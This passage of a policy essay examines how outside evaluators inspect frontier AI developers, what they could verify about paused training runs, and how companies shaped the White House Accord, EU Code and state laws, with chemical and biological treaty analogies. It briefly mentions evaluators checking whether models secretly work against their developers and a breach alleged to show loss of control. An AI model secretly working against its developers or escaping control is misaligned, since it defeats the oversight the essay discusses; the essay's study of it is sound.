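The calculation assumes that all progress stops for six weeks, but Amodei says in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, though by no means all. Anthropic finished three training runs between July and October. If those runs are comparable to the delayed one, six weeks is roughly the usual interval between runs, and a rival would have trouble telling the delay from an ordinary gap.

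### What have embedded evaluators been allowed to see?

Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem. Amodei and Altman both promised in September to give outsiders access close to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* explains that Anthropic compares the idea to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Inspectors who are there every day see how the bank normally works, including things nobody thought to report.

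Before September, evaluators mostly tested a model from outside or reviewed what a company had written about it. In May, for example, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of automating AI research out of control. METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines the review described. The review was worthwhile, but METR was checking an argument that Anthropic had chosen to make.

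NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from mid-October, says both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible and gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the access that its own risk assessment teams have. It cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

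METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has created two lower tiers, one for evaluators who receive less information but can publish without permission, and one for narrow reviews that need the company's approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz set out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the table compares them with METR's access at Anthropic.

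| Evaluator | What it examines | Team or time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Access to pre-approved staff; OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
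| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unknown | One training run; a broader study of monitoring is still under negotiation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Unknown | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

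Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements and considers the evaluators good choices, but he argues that the terms fall far short of what Altman promised. The engagements are short, and the evaluators can talk to only some staff and cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. His most important objection is that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job.

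Others are harsher. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to walk back quietly. OpenAI had fired Korbak and two other safety researchers. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was that they shared information improperly while working with outsiders. Whether or not the firings were justified, their former colleagues may now hesitate to tell evaluators anything embarrassing.

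OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the access over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. These are fair points about a pilot project, and some limits on access are reasonable. METR itself reported two security incidents this year, including the theft of a digital key to public models, though it believes no sensitive information was lost. But in a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, which promises independent assessments, and didn't mention Altman's pledge of employee-like access. If OpenAI now treats the Accord as its standard, it may have dropped Altman's stronger promise.

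Short access limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers initially got two days at OpenAI and eventually six. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident, according to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers.

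Anthropic's arrangement comes much closer to the promise, but Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that neither company is providing full employee-like access, because each has intellectual property to protect. The comparison with banks is also limited because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, whereas a bank inspector works for a regulator and the bank can't pick someone else. METR has some independence because it is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it access to models and computing credits.

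Another problem is the small number of reviewers. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks get whole teams of inspectors with decades of practice. Six people could easily spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents.

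### What could an evaluator tell a rival?

Suppose OpenAI agreed to delay its next training run as long as Anthropic delayed too. OpenAI would first want to know whether Anthropic had started. That is probably the easiest thing for an evaluator such as METR to certify, because pre-training a frontier model occupies a huge number of chips for weeks, and somebody with access to internal systems and staff should notice. METR wouldn't need to see the model's architecture, and a start date doesn't obviously fall into any category that Anthropic can redact.

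Anthropic's 14-day wait would be harder to verify. An evaluator could review records of how staff used a new model and check a sample of them. But safety work is exempt, so the evaluator could certify only that the records matched Anthropic's own definition of safety work, which a suspicious rival might not accept.

A promise to slow down in general would be harder still to check. Even with 11 weeks of privileged access, METR could only put Anthropic's speedup at between 1.3 and 3 times. If Anthropic cut its pace by a third, from double its old speed to 1.33 times, the new figure would still be within that range. So a developer could keep or break such a promise, and METR could not prove which with its current methods. Rivals would do better to agree on something an evaluator can count, such as training runs or days.

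Rivals would also have to take much of the evidence on trust. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most useful for its conclusions about the speedup. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. (This study began earlier and was separate from the embedded evaluators, who work under different terms.)

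McCandlish's argument is self-serving but may be right, because the evidence that would best convince a rival that Anthropic had slowed down could also help the rival speed up. An evaluator could avoid this problem by publishing only a verdict, for instance that no new pre-training run had started by a given date. The rival would then have to trust that the evaluator had sound judgement and enough access, which is easier if the same evaluator works inside both companies.

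KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report of August understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. Readers of the risk report could not have known this, because discovering it required giving outsiders access.

Disclosure can also come too late to be useful. The public learned in November about a model that had finished training in July, but a rival deciding each month whether to keep holding back would need to know much sooner.

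Even a clear finding may not settle whether a promise applies. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. If she is right, the promises to delay that Anthropic made conditional on competitors now apply to its models, but Anthropic officially decides whether it has crossed the threshold. McCandlish said on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

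An evaluator could currently tell rivals far more about Anthropic than about OpenAI. METR's work at OpenAI covers one training run, so METR couldn't certify that the company had no others under way. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If he can substantiate that, it will be because a court can order a company to hand over documents, which no embedded evaluator can do. Google, Meta and xAI are not known to have given evaluators access comparable to METR's at Anthropic, so for now rivals would have to rely on those companies' own statements.

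## What changes when the companies help negotiate the rules?

Governments, like rival companies, depend on developers for most of what they know about frontier models. This is one reason developers take part in so many negotiations over limits on their own products. A developer can supply technical facts, draft a text, sign it or have to obey it, sometimes all at once. Each role affects what it asks for and what it tells the other side.

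| Role | What a developer has reason to ask for | What it has reason to disclose or keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Source of technical facts | Definitions and measures that suit its own models | Discloses findings that support the rule it wants; keeps back trade secrets and awkward figures |
| Drafter | Wording that leaves its own plans intact | Says little about the options it left out |
| Signatory | Terms it already meets or can meet cheaply | Publicises its signature; has less reason to publicise a later failure |
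| Regulated party | Clear and narrow duties, time to comply, and one set of rules instead of many | Discloses what the law demands, and little that could become evidence against it |

A developer that supplies facts can strengthen the case for regulating itself. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June as a blueprint for federal rules, told American policymakers that there were early signs of recursive self-improvement and that AI raised concerns about hacking and biological misuse. A company that only wanted to be left alone would be unlikely to volunteer this. But developers also choose which facts officials see. METR later found that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's progress was accelerating, so an official who relied on that report in September would have worried too little.

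Companies can also make a government's reassurance more credible by endorsing it. On 3 December, six developers met members of the Trump administration's AI task force. According to CNA (2026), the White House said afterwards that both sides "reiterated the government's assessment" that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. The assessment may well be correct, but some of the companies endorsing it may have made the discoveries themselves.

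### Who wrote the White House Accord?

The main purpose of the December meeting was to discuss the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that Trump and six companies had signed on 29 September. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

Zuckerberg seems to have been the pledge's main author. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese president Xi Jinping. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) adds that they were discussing concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles the companies could accept, and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump. Huang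 helped win them over.

More than one outlet found anonymous sources for these accounts. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that five people confirmed the story to Politico, and that two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment. If the story is right, the two executives who did most to produce the Accord were the two who had publicly rejected a coordinated slowdown earlier that month.

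The Accord asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into technical systems they were not meant to enter.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
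3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Zuckerberg's views are easy to recognise in the accord. According to the text, most of which appears in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and should earn the confidence of its customers and the public. The accord calls for outside evaluators and sets no common limit, as he had argued in September. Other signatories may have asked for some of the same wording, and outsiders can't tell what they tried to add without seeing the earlier drafts.

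### Does the Accord slow anything down?

The Accord does not limit the pace of development. It has no capability threshold, no waiting period and no promise to stop. A company that finds a problem must fix it, which could delay a model, but the company decides what counts as a problem and whether to keep training in the meantime. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

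The Seoul commitments of 2024, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all accepted, include a promise to stop if no safeguard is enough. The Accord is weaker on this point because it has no such promise, but it is more specific about who inside and outside the company must check the safeguards.

The Accord doesn't require auditors to judge whether a company's targets are high enough, which limits what the audits can achieve. Suppose a company decides that its screening program should block 90 per cent of dangerous hacking requests. An auditor who confirms that it does can report that the control works as intended, even if the remaining 10 per cent are enough to cause a disaster. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text sets no common testing method and names no common auditor. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, but Crowell & Moring's *White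 House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says this may raise antitrust concerns of its own.

The Accord also has no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it creates no legal requirement and puts no agency in charge of compliance. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes the best case that the Accord could still have force. A company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't get one may be deceiving its customers, and the FTC can punish deception. The Cato Institute, which favours free markets, also thinks audits would help courts decide whether a company was reckless or just unlucky.

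This would work much better for some promises than for others. It would be easy to prove that a company had hired no auditor, but hard to prove that its controls were not "robust". The dates that came out of the 3 December meeting matter because they make it possible to see when a company has broken parts of the Accord.

| Deadline | What the companies are to do | How the White House described the obligation |
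|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The signatories "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | The companies "will aim" to |

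The board review is the step most likely to produce an uncomfortable finding, but it has the softest wording. It is also due on the same day as the standards, so a committee that meets on time may have little to review. The auditors start a month before the standards are due. CNA reports no deadline for finishing or publishing an audit.

The Accord requires less of some signatories than of others. Anthropic already had METR inside the company, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four evaluators in November. If those arrangements count as audits, the third layer adds little for either company. Google, Meta and xAI are not known to have anything comparable to METR's access at Anthropic. To his credit, Zuckerberg therefore seems to have drafted a text that requires more new work from his own company than from Anthropic, though how much more depends on how much he lets Meta's auditor see. Nvidia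 gives up very little, because most of its revenue comes from chips and the Accord covers only models.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the meeting. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* also lists executives from the chip maker AMD and the software company Palantir among those who attended but didn't sign. Their reasons are unknown. Microsoft's missing signature is weak evidence that it opposes regulation, since Nadella was calling for an emergency brake by October.

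### How Europe divided the work

In Europe, the companies commented on the rules but did not write them. The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on anyone who sells a general-purpose AI model there. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to fulfil those duties. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired the groups that wrote it. Roughly 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups could comment on the drafts.

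The chairs still gave model developers extra attention by holding separate workshops for them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, complained that this amounted to privileged access. The complaint has some basis, but the experts would have had trouble writing workable rules on model testing without asking the people who do it. The important difference from the Accord is that someone other than a developer decided what to do with the advice.

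The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Companies that sign it must decide in advance how much severe risk is acceptable, and may go on developing or selling a model only if its risks stay within that level. As in the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own level. But the Act behind the Code is a law, and the Commission can fine a company that breaches its duties under the Act up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code therefore comes closer than the Accord to limiting development, although it doesn't directly limit the pace of development.

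OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. Google signed but warned that parts of it might slow approvals or expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

Meta refused the Code but is still bound by the law, so it has to show the Commission by some other means that it complies. xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. Refusing gave Meta the freedom to propose its own method, but with less certainty that the Commission would accept it.

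Meta complained about legal uncertainty in the Code, although the Accord is far vaguer. Vague wording does little harm to a company that signs a voluntary text, since the company can choose the reading it likes. When a regulator can impose fines, the same wording is a risk, because the regulator may choose another reading. A company may therefore ask for clarity in one negotiation and flexibility in the next without being inconsistent, because its preference depends on who has the power to interpret the text.

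### What companies asked of American legislators

OpenAI published its federal blueprint the same day Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. The order asks developers to voluntarily give the government early access to new models. The final version allows 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier version. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this "the AI industry's latest victory" in avoiding heavier federal oversight.

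But the industry was divided. That same month, Amodei asked for mandatory testing rather than a voluntary review. Hassabis later proposed a standards body with the same 30-day period, but wanted its tests to become compulsory.

A company can praise federal rules in general while opposing the particular rules a state is about to pass, so its lobbying on state laws is a useful check on what it asks of Congress. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and would have let the state sue them. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that Congress should set the rules. Musk supported it.

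Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, above all that the state not be able to penalise a developer before harm had occurred. After the legislature made many of them, Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it. A year later, Anthropic endorsed a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Newsom signed it. Anthropic was already publishing a framework, so the law changed little for Anthropic but required its rivals to publish one too.

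In 2025, OpenAI instead asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would spare companies duplicate paperwork, which is reasonable, but it would also let them satisfy a state law by joining a scheme the state had not written and could not change.

People and companies on both sides of these disagreements have funded political groups. Brockman helped to fund Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's law on frontier models. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Brockman gave as an individual, but he is OpenAI's president and signed both the Accord and the company's November statement on limits.

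Congress is now considering the FRONTIER Act, which, according to Crowell & Moring, includes many of the Accord's principles, such as internal risk management and independent evaluation. The Accord itself says only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress does codify them, Zuckerberg's draft may prove more important than it looked in September, since legislators often start from a text that the affected companies have already accepted.

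The requests differ in who would bear the cost:

| Request | Cost to the company that makes it | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | High, since its own wait is 14 days | High for other frontier developers |
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators for every frontier developer | Low, since it already has them | Higher for developers that have none |
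| Anthropic: tighter export controls on chips | Little or none | High for Chinese developers and Nvidia |
| OpenAI: limits based partly on perplexity | High while its models lead | Low for followers until they catch up |
| OpenAI: one set of rules instead of many state ones | A saving | A saving for other developers; residents may lose stricter state protections |
| Meta: audits that each company arranges for itself | Moderate | Low for developers that already have evaluators |

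Export controls are the clearest case of a request that mainly burdens others. Amodei argues that they would make AI safer by giving American developers more time to be careful, but they would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The waiting period, by contrast, would burden leaders more than followers. With a 60-day wait, a leader whose new model doubles the speed of research would lose 30 days of progress, while a follower whose model adds 25 per cent would lose 12. A company that wanted to protect its lead would be foolish to ask for this rule, unless it expected to get an exemption or expected the rule to fail.

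### Companies at international talks

Most of the international activity came in the same few weeks as the Accord. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier AI models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders endorsed it. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and asked UN members to explore a new institution that could verify compliance and bring governments together when AI crosses a capability threshold. The United States, China, Britain and France did not endorse the call.

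Two days later, Sam Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported. They supplied facts and warnings but had no vote. Such briefings can still be influential, because few diplomats can judge a technical claim for themselves, and the council heard about the danger from two people who sell the product. The risk of relying on company heads is more that they frame the choices than that they exaggerate. Both men think developers should keep building more capable AI, so they are unlikely to argue for a ban.

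Developers are not known to have a role in the dialogue on AI that the United States and China agreed to in the same week. American executives can influence Washington's position in other ways, as Zuckerberg's conversation at the dinner for Xi suggests. But a promise by American companies cannot reassure Beijing much unless the American government backs it, and the Accord gives the government no enforcement power.

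In November, companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a French initiative, alongside governments. It had the support of six countries and 10 AI companies when Canada joined, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut systems down when things go wrong. The signatories also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* suggests this would make different companies' models easier to compare.

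The promise to shut down a misbehaving system goes further than anything in the Accord, but the Paris call isn't binding either. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the call's contents. He still expected it to fail, because earlier voluntary standards had not worked without regulators to follow up.

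No single text has attracted all the leading developers:

| Developer | EU Code (2025) | White House Accord (September 2026) | Paris call (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Drafted and signed | Did not sign |
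| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed | Unknown |
| Mistral | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |

Meta is the only company in the table that signed nothing except the text its own chief executive had drafted. That fits the idea that drafters get terms they like, but Meta's general dislike of outside control would explain it equally well. Google signed an enforceable code in Europe and a voluntary one in Washington but not the Paris call, and its reasons are not public.

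Governments have commercial interests too. Shortly before Canada joined the Paris call, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that his government would invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, one of the companies that signed. A government that owns part of a developer loses money if strict rules reduce the developer's value.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company has a lot at stake in the details of a rule and will pay experts to track them, while each member of the public has little at stake and mostly doesn't notice.

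Rules that impose fixed costs can give a large company an advantage over smaller ones. If audits cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.02 per cent of that on audits, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends half. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, had this advantage in mind when he accused Amodei of regulatory capture.

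The strongest form of the charge doesn't depend on anyone lying. In the 1980s, the economist Bruce Yandle described alliances of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it removed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists' sincerity made the ban easier to pass without reducing the bootleggers' profits. A frontier developer can be both at once. Amodei may fully believe his warnings and still unintentionally end up with rules that suit Anthropic, because his staff see flaws much sooner in a rule that would hurt the company than in one that would help it.

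Critics of the industry usually raise one of two opposite complaints. Sacks fears rules so heavy that only the largest companies can follow them, while Martin-Bariteau fears rules too light to change anything. The Accord fits the second complaint much better. It can't keep competitors out, since nobody has to sign it, but it lets an administration that dislikes regulation claim to have dealt with the problem, which benefits companies if the Accord takes the place of a stronger rule.

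The best reply is that only some developers behave as capture theory predicts, pressing a reluctant government for rules that suit them. In Washington, Amodei is asking for tougher rules than the administration wants. His five principles would keep companies liable for harm and let a regulator block Anthropic's own models. They would apply only to frontier developers, which answers much of Sacks's complaint about costs. The leading companies also disagree too much to capture regulation together. Meta drafted a text that set no limits, and Anthropic signed it but then asked Congress to set them.

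This reply works well for Amodei's waiting period and badly for the Accord. It also doesn't cover the later stages of lawmaking, when a company that supports a strict principle in public can weaken the definitions, exemptions and deadlines that decide whether the principle has any effect. Most of Amodei's proposal has not reached those stages, so nobody can yet say how Anthropic would behave.

### How to tell self-interest from concern

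Many of the things developers do would make sense whether they acted mainly from concern or mainly from self-interest, so these actions reveal little about motive. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the two motives equally likely. If a concerned company would sign the Accord 90 per cent of the time and a self-interested one 80 per cent of the time, a signature raises the probability of concern only from 50 to 53 per cent. If a concerned company would support a costly, enforceable wait 60 per cent of the time and a self-interested one 10 per cent of the time, support for that rule raises the probability from 50 to 86 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the calculation illustrates why commitments that cost a company little deserve so little weight.

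The most informative evidence would be a company asking for a rule that would hurt it more than its rivals and is likely to become law. Amodei's waiting period meets the first condition. Support for it will be stronger evidence once a committee in Congress is ready to vote on it, since a company risks nothing by supporting a bill that has no chance of passing. Legislators could learn a lot by comparing a company's public statements with the changes its lobbyists request in private, and could publish those changes. Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 were public, so outsiders know it asked California to give up penalties before harm occurs.

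That history also shows how hard the evidence can be to interpret. In 2024, Anthropic didn't want a state to be able to act before a model caused harm, but in 2026 it wants the federal government to have that power. A critic can say that the company prefers strict rules now that it is large enough to afford them. Amodei can say that the models became more dangerous, and the Hugging Face breach supports him. Anthropic's behavior would help distinguish between these explanations if it fell well behind its rivals. If it was acting from concern, it should still want the limits then, and should want them to apply to the leading company without making it harder to regulate that company's competitors.

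Disclosure against a company's interest is another good sign. OpenAI published its perplexity record even though the figures could help rivals and would show when it had crossed a limit. Anthropic let METR report that the company's risk assessment had been too reassuring, although Anthropic removed much of the supporting detail. Meta, Google and xAI are due to choose their auditors under the Accord by 31 December, which gives them a chance to do something similar. A company that lets its auditor publish an unfavourable report without needing its approval will have conceded more than the Accord requires.

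## What did other industries do when limits on their own products were negotiated?

Most of the limits that AI developers have asked for do not exist yet, so nobody knows how the companies would behave once the details were being negotiated. Chemical makers, drug companies, producers of ozone-destroying gases and companies that make DNA to order have already had to respond to proposed limits on products that were mostly useful.

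### Chemical makers and the Chemical Weapons Convention

American chemical companies lobbied against the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas in war, and helped persuade the Senate not to ratify it. Some of them had made poison gas during the First World War. By 1978, their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, was supporting talks on a much stronger ban. The eventual treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993 and prohibits countries from making or owning chemical weapons as well as using them.

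*The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, gives three reasons for the change. The companies no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They thought they would do better by helping to shape the treaty than by waiting for governments to impose one. And they had learned from public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam how much military work could damage their reputation. In 1990, American companies went beyond statements and refused to sell the Army an ingredient it needed for new nerve-gas weapons.

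The ban therefore did the industry little harm, but inspections to enforce it could expose trade secrets. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, is one chemical step away from mustard gas, so inspectors would have to visit ordinary commercial plants. There, a trained engineer could read the temperature and pressure of a process from instrument panels, identify suppliers from container labels, and learn what else a plant makes from residue in a valve.

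The industry and the government tested this worry with trial inspections. At a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, the inspection team included a company engineer who didn't know the site and whose job was to steal its secrets. In two and a half days, he learned enough about the process to save a competitor significant time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this close to a worst case, since he had no real inspecting to do and was watched less closely than the rest of the team. *Industry, business support CWC*, a White House fact sheet kept online by the Federation of American Scientists, says the association took part in seven full trials.

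Industry experts also met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva, and the treaty contains many of the protections they wanted:

- For common industrial chemicals, inspectors give 120 hours' notice and stay no more than 24 hours.
- A plant can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate in advance which areas and records inspectors may see.
- It can ask for samples to stay on site, and for a test that shows only whether a forbidden chemical is present.
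- A government can reject individual inspectors, who must keep what they learn secret for five years after leaving the job.

Besides asking for less inspection, the chemical companies proposed extending it to more plants. In 1991 the American industry association and its foreign counterparts suggested random inspections of every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, instead of concentrating on the mostly Western plants that handled the riskiest chemicals. This would have caught more cheating and spread the burden to foreign competitors. Negotiators accepted part of the idea. The American government liked it at first, but held back when it realised that inspectors might get into sensitive military sites.

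By the time the Senate debated ratification, the treaty also gave American companies a reason to fear their country staying out. Members would have to stop exporting certain ingredients to non-members three years after the treaty took effect, and eCFR, the online code of American regulations, still contains such a ban. The United States had itself insisted on these penalties to pressure countries that refused to join. The association estimated that they would put $500 million to $600 million a year of American chemical trade at risk if the Senate rejected the treaty. That was a small amount compared with the industry's annual sales of over $365 billion, and the association had backed the treaty long before, so the penalties probably strengthened its support more than they created it.

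Opponents of the treaty made an argument similar to the charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic. At an April hearing, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, pointed out that the association spoke for 191 companies while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who said that big companies' skill at dealing with bureaucracies is a barrier to smaller ones. The Commerce Department replied that about 2,000 sites would have to report anything, that over 90 per cent of those would fill in a short form once a year, and that inspectors would visit about 40 sites a year. A trade association of mostly small chemical companies also backed the treaty, which weakens the opponents' argument.

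The worry about spying was harder to dismiss. Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described a mock inspection of a rocket propellant plant in which samples taken outside the building revealed classified information about the fuel and how the plant made it. Covering equipment doesn't prevent this kind of leak. The Senate still approved the treaty later that month.

### Drug companies and the Biological Weapons Convention

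The Biological Weapons Convention had banned germ weapons since 1975, but it had no formal way to monitor compliance (Tucker, 1998, *Strengthening the BWC*). In the 1990s, governments negotiated a protocol, or addition to the treaty, that would have created one. Drug companies made medicines and vaccines, so they too had no banned product to give up, but unlike the chemical makers, they fought the proposed inspections.

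Drug companies had more to lose from a leak. A new drug took 10 to 12 years and about $360 million to develop in the 1990s, and a competitor who obtained a living production strain could simply grow it. The industry also became warier of foreign inspectors after the State Department arranged for Russian officials to visit a Pfizer plant in Indiana in 1994 and handled the visit very poorly.

According to Seachrist, who covered the dispute for the trade publication BioWorld, the companies wanted countries to declare a lot of information and allow challenge inspections, which happen when one country accuses another of a violation. They offered this as an alternative to random and routine visits, which they rejected as useless for catching violators. They were partly right, since a laboratory can clean up before a visit it expects. But routine visits make it harder to lie in a declaration, and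 they don't require anyone to make an accusation.

A challenge inspection can also be hard to start. Negotiators considered one rule that would let an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of the votes were against it, and another that would require three quarters in favour, so that a little over a quarter could block it. Companies that feared false accusations and countries with something to hide both had reason to prefer the second rule.

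The two sides had some common ground. In 2000 FAS and PhRMA, the drug companies' trade association, published a joint paper on the confidentiality of visits. It described rules under which inspectors would first negotiate their access with the host country. The host could protect confidential information but would have to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions another way. The chemical treaty also uses this approach, called managed access.

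On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the text would not make violations easier to detect and would "put national security and confidential business information at risk". According to the Arms Control Association, no other country at the talks opposed the protocol. The Acronym Institute recorded that the talks ended in August without a final report.

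Mahley denied that drug companies' lobbying had decided the matter, and scholarship on the episode largely supports him, treating the industry as a contributing factor. The companies' demands for managed access weakened the inspection plan, which gave officials more reason to doubt that it would work. But the Defense Department and the CIA had their own objections, because inspectors might have exposed their secret research on defending against germ weapons. A government that wanted the protocol could also have overruled the companies. Elisa Harris, who coordinated policy on biological weapons in the Clinton White House, wrote that Clinton's administration would have "embraced" the protocol. If she was right, the change of government mattered more than the lobbying, which both administrations faced.

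In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) called the US decision to reject the protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. A few years later, after the protocol had been abandoned, CSIS, a Washington think tank, got more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections of their own facilities, modeled on the chemical industry's work.

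### DuPont and the ozone layer

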